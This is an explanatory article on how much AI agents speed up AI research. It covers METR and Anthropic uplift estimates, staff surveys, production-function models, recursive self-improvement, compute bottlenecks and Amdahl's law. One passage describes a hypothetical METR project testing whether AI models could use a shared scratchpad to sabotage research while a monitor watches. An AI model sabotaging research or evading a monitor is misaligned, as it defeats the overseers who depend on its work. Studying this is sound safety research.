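He then uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which research output is

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time spent coding. If β is one half and code rises eightfold while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83. This is the same rule as in the example with documents and code changes.

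Extra code may be nearly useless without more ideas to test, so Kwa uses a more general formula in which σ measures how easily code can replace other work. If σ is 0.5, code and other work depend heavily on each other, and researchers shift time to other work as coding gets faster. Coding falls to 17% of their day, so an eightfold rise in code output requires agents to make an hour of coding 23 times as productive. The uplift is 2.75. If σ is 2, code replaces other work easily and coding takes up 83% of the day. The same rise in code output then requires a speed-up of only 4.8, and the uplift is 2.91.

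The estimate hardly moves because of a coincidence. Near σ = 1, the effect of changing σ is proportional to

$$\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}-\ln M$$

where M is the increase in code. This is zero when M equals e², or 7.39, which is very close to eight. If code output had risen thirtyfold, the choice of σ would matter a great deal.

The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa set it at one half because that was roughly the median answer when he asked people what was reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. If coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of $8^{1/3}$, which is exactly two. If it took a quarter, the uplift is about 1.7. The claim that uplift exceeds two therefore holds only if coding took more than a third of their time.

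Agents probably speed up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa accounts for this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, and gets an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. The weights he gives the two kinds of code do not match how he assumes time is split between them. Making them match gives about 2.4 to 2.8, so the conclusion still holds.

Kwa's assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before is harder to defend, since AI may use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, ten developers worked both with and without AI, and with AI they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Kwa's middle estimate from that trial is 1.83 times. If Anthropic's code is longer than it needs to be by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold instead of 8-fold, and the uplift drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity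 explains much more of the increase. Code per person had already reached 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and later 8 times with models that seem hardly more verbose.

Researchers may also merge code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Some people may enjoy coding with agents and do too much of it, which would break the assumption that they spend their time where it is most valuable.

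Nate Rush, one of the players in the exercise, thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher but says Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is worth very little, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. The uplift could also be higher than Kwa estimates, because if AI speeds up everything other than coding by a factor of 1.3, Kwa's estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

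Kwa settles on a speedup of about 2.5x. A range of 1.6x to 3.2x fits the arguments on both sides, and he is right that Anthropic could narrow that range with data it already has, such as how its researchers divide their time now.

### From two times to twelve

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains for themselves, and the figures have risen quickly. An early system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, reported a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold among heavy users, according to *wunan's Shortform*. By March 2026 the median was fourfold. In autumn 2026, staff using the most capable internal model reported a 12-fold gain over working without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026). It describes the 12-fold figure as an average, while Infobae gives it as the upper end.

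The figure of 12 is based on interviews and the informal polls, which staff answered on Slack. METR discounted the polls because staff put little effort into them, and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's earlier surveys in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, saying that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that it had itself struggled to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. The later poll on Claude Mythos Preview had 130, but a larger sample does not correct a mistake that most respondents make.

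Anthropic's staff may well be answering a different question from the one forecasters care about. METR suspects that respondents to the company's surveys imagine doing all their current tasks by hand, which gives the uplift on new tasks. That would make the high figures less puzzling. In the example with documents and code changes, an agent that makes coding eight times faster gives an uplift of 4.5 on new tasks, close to the four that staff reported in March, but an uplift in value of only 2.8. An answer of 12 corresponds to coding 23 times faster and an uplift in value of 4.8, which a few Cadillac tasks would lower further.

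The rise from 4 to 12 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Uplift on new tasks moves further away from uplift in value as agents improve, so people's estimates can exaggerate the trend as well as the level. In the example, uplift on new tasks triples, from 4 to 12, while uplift in value rises about 1.8-fold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter test. AI makes staff four times more productive if Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI but have all its technical staff able to do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring, including in meetings and while thinking as well as while coding. The article considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. Even Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly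 how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity. Managers see what a team delivers, and have less reason to confuse the pleasure of building something quickly with its value.

### What would you give up?

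OpenAI surveyed 101 of its research staff on what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, as reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* and in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

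The second answer implies an uplift of 1.67, since 60 people with agents would be as good as 100 without. This is a parallel uplift, because it compares AI to extra people instead of faster ones. Extra people have to coordinate, so the same benefit would usually correspond to a smaller serial uplift. The 1.67 figure is well below Kwa's estimate for Anthropic. A team that believed its agents made everyone 12 times as productive should be willing to give up 92% of its people. Converting the 30% of compute into an uplift would require estimating how much compute and labour each contribute to progress.

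Asking people about a trade makes them think about alternatives they know. A researcher may have no idea how long last month's work would have taken by hand, but she can imagine her team without four of its ten members. She also has to judge the web pages by their worth to the team, because she would lose colleagues to keep them.

Such questions have their own biases. People may hesitate to call their colleagues dispensable, which would make the figure too low. On the other hand, a team that lost its agents would be left with code the agents wrote and habits that depend on them, so it might give up more to keep them than they had added to its output. The choice put to OpenAI staff was also hypothetical, and nobody had to lose a colleague because of their answer.

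The answers to METR's survey were noisy. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but some would give up more than their entire estimated pay. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 guess the salaries from people's employers and locations. METR considers the result weak evidence, mainly because most of the benefit of an employee's tools goes to the employer. It suggests asking in a future survey what the employer would accept to go without the tools, and actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month so that the answers have consequences.

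OpenAI reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up from about $1,500 in September. Over 250 working days, October's rate comes to $600,000 per researcher. Running its own models costs OpenAI less than the list price, but chips running agents can't run experiments at the same time. If OpenAI is spending sensibly, its agents are worth at least what it gives up to run them, and they could be worth far more.

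## How does faster work by researchers turn into faster AI progress?

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. Whether new models improve much faster depends on how well extra labour can replace extra experiments and how quickly the easy ideas run out. It also depends on how much of the improvement has come from research, since companies also improve models by training them on more chips.

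### Ten times the labour, the same chips

The Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa applied to code and other work can also combine labour and compute. Let R be research output, L research labour (including whatever AI adds to it) and E experiment compute, each set to 1 at today's level. Then

$$R = L^{a}E^{1-a}$$

where a is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. With equal weights, a is one half. If labour rises tenfold and compute stays the same, output rises by a factor of $10^{0.5}$, or 3.2. Compute never becomes a hard limit in this function. A millionfold rise in labour would get a thousand times as much research out of the same chips.

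A more general function has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) and can include such a limit:

$$R=\left(aL^{\rho}+(1-a)E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here ρ is the substitution parameter. At ρ = 1, labour and compute are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and the further ρ falls below 0, the less one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

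With equal weights and ρ = −1, tenfold labour gives

$$R=\frac{1}{0.5/10+0.5/1}=\frac{1}{0.55}\approx 1.8$$

Unlimited labour would remove the first term and leave 1/0.5, so adding labour can at most double output. The same limit would apply if every result took equal time in labour and computing, one after the other, because eliminating the labour time would only halve the total.

| Substitution parameter ρ (elasticity σ) | Output with 10x labour | With 100x labour | With unlimited labour |
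|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (2.58) | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |
| 0, Cobb-Douglas (1) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.15 (0.87) | 2.9 | 6.8 | about 100 |
| −1 (0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In every row, 10% more labour gives about 5% more output, so a company that has only ever made small changes to the balance between people and chips would have little idea which row describes it.

### From research output to better models

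Research improves a company's algorithms. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally good model with half the compute. A standard model of innovation, which economists first used for whole economies, gives the speed of improvement as

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

θ only sets the units. λ describes what happens when a company does more research at once, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, a company whose algorithms have become twice as efficient needs twice as much research output to keep improving them by the same percentage each year. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, as Cunningham and colleagues note, steady growth has required ever more research.

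Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, so forecasters multiply algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T and call the product effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At those rates, algorithms account for about 42% of the doublings in effective compute, and training compute accounts for the other 58%.

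Suppose a company's researchers become ten times as productive, and λ is 1. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, research output rises 3.2-fold, and algorithms at first improve 3.2 times as fast. Training compute grows no faster than before, so overall progress is about 1.9 times as fast (0.42 × 3.2 + 0.58). If ρ were −1, overall progress would be only 1.35 times as fast.

### Cotra's calculation in reverse

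Ajeya Cotra of METR worked through the same chain backwards in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She started from METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled and asked how much faster the researchers must have become.

She first assumes that training compute is growing no faster than before. All the extra progress then has to come from algorithms improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because METR's figure is uncertain and AI may not explain all of it. Next she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas example. Labour then has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, she argues that months of faster progress have used up easy ideas sooner than usual, so keeping up the new pace now takes more labour than reaching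 it did. She therefore estimates an uplift of perhaps 10.

Cotra means a serial uplift, which she doubts Anthropic could have achieved however many people it hired. She also calls the figure very uncertain, and each step of her estimate adds to that uncertainty.

The first step depends on how much algorithms contributed to the old pace. If they contributed half, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If they contributed two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra's range is therefore consistent with algorithms having mattered at least as much as chips. If they contributed 42%, as in the estimates above, they would have to improve 3.4 times as fast, and labour would have to rise 11-fold even before accounting for easy ideas running out. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower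 the required speed-up in algorithms to 2.7 times and the required rise in labour to 7-fold.

How much of the acceleration comes from AI also matters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. If algorithms supplied half to two thirds of the earlier pace, they would have to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast to produce that speedup, and research labour would have to rise four- to sixfold.

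Cotra's equal weights make the largest difference. The table gives the labour uplift needed for algorithms to improve two or three times as fast.

| Assumption | Algorithms 2x faster | Algorithms 3x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labour has two thirds of the weight | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour has one third of the weight | 8 | 27 |
| CES, equal weights, ρ = −0.15 | 4.3 | 11 |
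| CES, equal weights, ρ = −1 | unlimited | impossible |

In his own model, Kwa gives labour only 12% to 35% of the weight. Even at 35%, improving algorithms three times as fast would take 23 times the labour. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Kwa counts additional workers (parallel uplift) while Cotra counts faster ones.

Cotra's allowance for used-up ideas may be too small. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and have been improving 2.5 times as fast as that for three months. They are now 1.5 times as efficient as they would have been at the normal pace. If λ and β are equal, the company needs 1.5 times as much research output to keep up the faster pace, and so 2.3 times as much labour. The labour uplift it needs therefore rises from 6.25 at the start to 14 after three months, and would reach 32 after six. If the difficulty of finding ideas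 rises more slowly, so that λ is 1.4 times β, the uplift needed is 11 after three months and 20 after six.

On the other hand, agents may save compute as well as labour. If they helped researchers learn as much from experiments using half the compute, the effect would be the same as doubling the compute available for experiments. Labour would then have to rise only 3.1-fold, instead of 6.25-fold, for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast.

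Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match is weak evidence because reasonable changes to her assumptions give anything from about 3 to 30, and staff probably overstate their gains. With Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain for Anthropic in the spring, the same equations give overall progress 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as before. Agents have improved since then, but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3. The calculation does show that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably made researchers several times more productive, unless it also saves a lot of compute.

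### When does progress sustain itself?

As an AI company's models improve, they do more of its research, which helps it build better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of its links, and progress accelerates by itself if

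$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The return to research, λ/β, compares how much more research adds with how fast ideas get harder to find. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research output rises when AI capabilities C improve, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much capabilities improve when algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Judging by past models, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capabilities. With a return of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research output, so the loop sustains itself only if models that score 4.5 points higher at least double research output, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus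 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI, and Opus 4.8. If uplift rose from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in early 2026, it grew by 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high. It also describes labour, and with equal weights a fourfold rise in labour only doubles research output, so output would have grown by 4.4% per point.

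The 15% threshold depends on uncertain estimates. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is between the low and high estimates of observed growth (4.4% and 9%). Whitfill and Cunningham (2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*) call the calculation "very loose" in a METR note about the paper and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Early models added almost nothing to research, so if the fourfold gain was real, recent models must have added more per point than the 9% average.

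An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total cost to 55%, a 1.8-fold gain, and improving it further can never bring the total below half. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the low-hanging fruit quickly, but long-run progress depends on whether better robots can reach higher.

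Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to some kinds of work. Agents are best at tasks whose results can be checked, so they could improve the algorithms that produce better coding agents without making models much better at messier work. Progress in algorithms would then speed up while the economic value of AI rose much more slowly.

### If AI did all the research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if agents could do all of AI research. More efficient software would then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so research labour would grow in proportion to A. If research needs only that labour, A can replace R in the equation for improvement, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, meaning that the return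 to research, r, is above 1.

They cite estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At those values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. But two of the three 90% intervals for r extend well below 1, where progress would slow down instead, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

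Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that the estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. If labour and compute grew at similar rates and mattered equally, the return to labour alone would be half the estimate, or 0.6 to 0.95. Progress by AI researchers using a fixed number of chips would then slow over time, even at the highest of the three central values. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* reaches the more optimistic conclusion that software is probably improving fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, but it treats fixed compute as one of two major obstacles.

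Before full automation, the speed of progress also depends on how AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between how much AI research a given chip can do and how many research tasks still require people. In its model, every task depends on the others, so running more copies of an AI that can't do certain tasks eventually brings no further gain. Only AI that can take over more of those tasks removes the limit. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

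### Is experiment compute the limit?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers about a future with abundant AI labour, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips, so more labour would not bring enormous speed-ups.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies respond by using many more chips per employee, the two are good substitutes, but if chips per employee barely change, companies need both.

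For each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, companies used 2.6% more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which falls in the first row of the earlier table, where labour readily replaces compute. But as models grew, so did the compute needed to test an idea on a model close to the largest size. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of such tests a company could run, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra tests.

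The two results have opposite implications for an AI research force on a fixed number of chips. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate without limit as long as λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's weight must be greater than β. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

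Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle which version is right. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments relative to the largest model, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Epoch AI for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would distort the result only if the true ratio changed over time. The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. Another method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the point at which the two inputs stop being good substitutes.

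Much therefore depends on whether small experiments remain informative as models grow. Researchers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand for the price of one full-sized test. But the tests still become more expensive as the largest models grow, so this alone doesn't remove the limit. AI would have to improve the predictions so that ever smaller tests were enough. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider this plausible, and add that some algorithmic progress needs no experiments.

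Some improvements work only at large scale, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first phase of training have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If algorithmic gains inherently depend on scale, a company that stopped adding training compute would soon run out of them, however much research it did. But companies may have found these improvements because they were looking for methods that suited ever larger models. In that case, researchers with a fixed number of chips might find other methods that work at that scale.

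Even if compute limits progress, that limit may be far off. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A company with 5,000 researchers would then have 4,000 times as much labour. If all of it were useful and experiments kept the same chips, research output would rise 63-fold under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, 19-fold with ρ at −0.15, and twofold with ρ at −1. In the last two cases σ is below 1, which rules out unlimited acceleration, but a 19-fold rise would still transform the field. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the initial speed-up of software progress from full automation at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

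METR's measurement is evidence against the strictest limit. If labour and compute have equal weights and ρ is −1, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast, but they would have to do so for overall progress to double. So if AI really has doubled the pace at Anthropic, compute must limit progress less strictly than this, unless agents also save compute.

### How two models turn this into dates

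Kwa's eight-parameter model, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), combines most of these parts in two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v\,(\ln CS-\ln E_{50})}}$$

S is software efficiency, the same idea as A above. C is now compute and L is human labour alone, while α and ζ (zeta) measure how much each contributes. The fraction f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes a task takes no noticeable time once AI does it, and that people move to the remaining tasks. If AI does half the tasks, people put twice as much work into the other half, and research labour effectively doubles. It rises tenfold if AI does 90% of the tasks, and a hundredfold at 99%.

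In the second equation, f is the share of tasks AI can do, and it depends on effective compute, which is C times S. $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all tasks, and v determines how fast f rises. Kwa thinks going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Going from 73% to 88% takes the same factor again, and f never quite reaches 100%.

Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. He puts f at 25% to 50% in that month. With the midpoints of his ranges and constant growth, f reaches 99% in autumn 2031, close to his median date in 2032. That median comes from his full model, in which automation speeds up software progress and compute grows more slowly after 2029. He gives it as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

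The date depends most on v. The same simple calculation gives early 2029 with the fastest automation in Kwa's range and mid-2034 with the slowest. The other important input is β, because software progress slows if ideas quickly get harder to find. The weights of labour and compute, which mattered a lot in Cotra's calculation, have little effect on the date because both inputs grow so fast in this model that progress continues whichever matters more.

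Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes his inputs as educated guesses. He could not test it on earlier years, because AI did little of the research before 2025. Cotra's figures suggest the model may be too slow. A tenfold uplift corresponds to an f of 90%, which the simple calculation reaches only in early 2029.

Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, a much more detailed model that a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project built to predict when AI will reach certain milestones. These include the Automated Coder, which could do all of a company's coding, and superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

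| | Kwa's model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 | 33 |
| Source of software efficiency | a direct input | estimated from time horizons |
| Labour and compute | Cobb-Douglas | CES with ρ around −0.15 |
| More work on one task can replace work on another | no | slightly |
| AI eventually does all coding | no | yes |
| Research taste | part of other work | modelled separately |
| AI's effect on the wider economy | left out | left out |

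The AI Futures Model has two phases. In the first, AI automates coding at a rate that depends on its time horizon. In the second, most of the acceleration comes from research taste, which is skill in choosing which experiments to run. Better taste produces more progress from the same chips, so it could partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Kwa's model has no second phase, and he warns that progress after the automation of research could be faster than his model predicts.

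The detailed model depends heavily on time horizons, which have become hard to measure. One input determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. According to Kwa, changing that input alone can move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He therefore left time horizons out of his model and would rather use estimates of uplift.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the current version of the group's model, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier version had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's report suggests that this assumption was wrong. Less than three months before November 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress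 at least 1.7-fold by that month.

Lifland and colleagues responded by running the model as before and keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The resulting dates depend on what else the futures must match. If they must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, research is automated more slowly than with the November figure alone. This method selects the best-fitting parameter values but does not change the equations. If the model missed the acceleration because an equation is wrong, the same error will affect the new dates.

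## Which steps would still take time if agents built everything within hours?

In Kwa's model, people move straight to the remaining tasks as AI takes over the others. But in a single project, those tasks often have to wait for a training run to finish or a colleague to reply. Such steps are serial, meaning each must finish before the next can begin, and adding workers cannot shorten them. If agents built everything within hours, serial steps would take up almost all of a project's duration.

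### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and agents make a share p of it s times faster. That share now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for computers that split a program among many processors. However fast the agents become, p/s can only shrink towards zero, so the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

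| Share of the project that agents speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If agents can speed up only a quarter of a project, its total duration will be nearly the same whether they work ten times or a hundred times as fast as people. A forecast of project duration therefore depends mainly on how much of the work agents can't speed up.

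### Six weeks for eight hours of agent work

In his note on METR's exercise, Kwa imagines a future METR project in enough detail to estimate that share. METR wants to know whether AI models could use a shared scratchpad to sabotage research while a monitor watches them. These are the steps that determine when the project ends:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| A researcher thinks of ideas and writes a design | 2 days |
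| An agent builds the test and the systems to run it | 3 hours |
| METR's leadership gives provisional approval | 2 days |
| METR fine-tunes public models and waits for access to an unreleased one | 10 days |
| An agent analyses the first results and drafts a report | 1 hour |
| An agent tests the unreleased and fine-tuned models | 2 days |
| The researcher reads what those models did | 2 days |
| An agent revises the analysis | 1 hour |
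| The researcher and an agent write the version for review | 2 days |
| METR's leadership reviews it | 5 days |
| The AI company reviews the findings | 14 days |
| An agent makes the changes | 2 hours |
| METR reviews the report again | 3 days |

The steps would take 42 days and a few hours in total, including 24 days for approval and review. Kwa estimates that the agents' work would take about eight hours and everything else roughly 1,000 hours, counting nights and weekends.

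Three more steps run during the ten days of fine-tuning. An agent tests public models for five days, the researcher helps to repair broken tasks for three days, and contractors spend six days checking a sample of the results. Neither faster contractors nor immediate access to the unreleased model would save any time, because the fine-tuning would still take ten days.

Kwa says the three-hour building step would have taken two weeks or more in 2024. He doesn't calculate the effect on the whole project, but adding two weeks to 42 days gives 56 days, so the agents make the project 56/42, or about 1.3, times as fast. In Amdahl's terms, building took a quarter of the old project, and speeding up that quarter 112-fold saves almost as much time as making it instant. The 1.3 figure is somewhat uncertain because Kwa gives no 2024 times for the analysis and drafting. If all the work that agents now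 do had taken four weeks, the old project would have lasted 70 days and the speed-up would be 1.7.

The players in the exercise could feel three to five times as productive because they were estimating how much work they got through, and the game covered only two simulated days. A ten-day training run could not finish in that time, and a 14-day review could not hold anyone up because the player could work on something else until the game ended. Tom Cunningham noticed that he was soon limited by the time needed to start new runs and get comments from other people, but he never had to wait through those delays.

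Even over six weeks, the two figures could both be right. The researcher in Kwa's project has about nine days of her own work, including the repairs. Building the test by hand would have added ten working days, so agents roughly halve her work but make the project only 1.3 times as fast. The comparisons also differ because the players' baseline was the agents of February 2026, which could already do some of the building. If those agents would have needed three days for the building, the imaginary agents would shorten the project by only about 7%.

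### Inner and outer loops

In real projects, researchers repeat steps. A researcher goes back to her code after a disappointing result, and she may go back to the design after a reviewer objects. Kwa describes this as a set of nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent writes and corrects code within minutes. In the middle loop, which takes hours, the researcher runs short experiments and looks at the results. The outer loop takes days or weeks because it includes training runs, collecting data from people, and review by colleagues.

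Agents speed up the inner loop most, and this shortens a project much more if it also reduces the number of outer loops. Suppose a project needs four outer loops of ten days, with five days of coding before each. It takes 60 days, and instant coding cuts that to 40, a speed-up of 1.5. If the researcher also uses the agents to find mistakes earlier and needs only two outer loops, the project takes 20 days and the speed-up is 3. But the players in METR's exercise tended to try ideas before they had thought them through. If that habit raised the number of outer loops to six, the project would take 60 days, the same as without agents.

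The AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed in March 2024 similarly distinguished between small and large experiments. Coding time was the main limit on small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Bugs caused little delay in large experiments, because researchers had usually fixed them at a smaller scale.

### Starting early and guessing ahead

Kwa and Cunningham suggest several ways to reduce waiting, such as starting long experiments before anyone knows whether the project needs them. In Kwa's project, METR could request access to the unreleased model and begin fine-tuning while its leadership was still deciding whether to approve the work. This would save two days if they approved it, but if they didn't, METR would have wasted up to two days of fine-tuning and troubled an AI company unnecessarily.

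Guessing further ahead means running more experiments. Suppose each experiment takes ten days, and its result determines which of three experiments should come next. Three experiments in a row take 30 days. A team that starts every possible experiment at once finishes in ten, but it runs 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 experiments when it needs only three. If an agent could guess each result correctly 80% of the time, the team could start only the three experiments in the most likely sequence, and would finish in ten days 64% of the time. Otherwise it would have to run at least one more experiment. Starting experiments before earlier results are in makes sense when chips are idle or a deadline is close. Where experiments already queue for chips, as one of Forethought's interviewees described, a run that turns out to be useless also delays somebody else's project.

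Cunningham suggests having agents predict how the outside world will respond. For each draft report, an agent would give its best guess, with reasons, at the comments of three named colleagues, the results of a survey or benchmark, and the reaction on Twitter. He would revise the draft until he could learn nothing more from these guesses, then send it out.

Predicted comments save time when they spare the author a round of review. If they made the last internal review in Kwa's project unnecessary, the project would end three days (7%) sooner. A wrong prediction wastes perhaps an hour of the author's time on an objection nobody had, as long as the real reviewer still reads the report. It does more harm when it replaces the review, because reviewers are most useful when they notice something the author did not expect, and an agent that has worked from the author's own notes may well miss the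 same thing. A prediction also could not replace the 14-day company review, since METR presumably needs the company's actual answer.

Predicted data needs similar care. A simulated survey can reveal that a question is badly worded, but it provides no new evidence about what people think. Benchmark results may be easier to predict, since AI systems have sometimes beaten experts at judging which of two research ideas would score better. If so, a team could skip experiments whose results seem obvious, though it might miss some surprising results.

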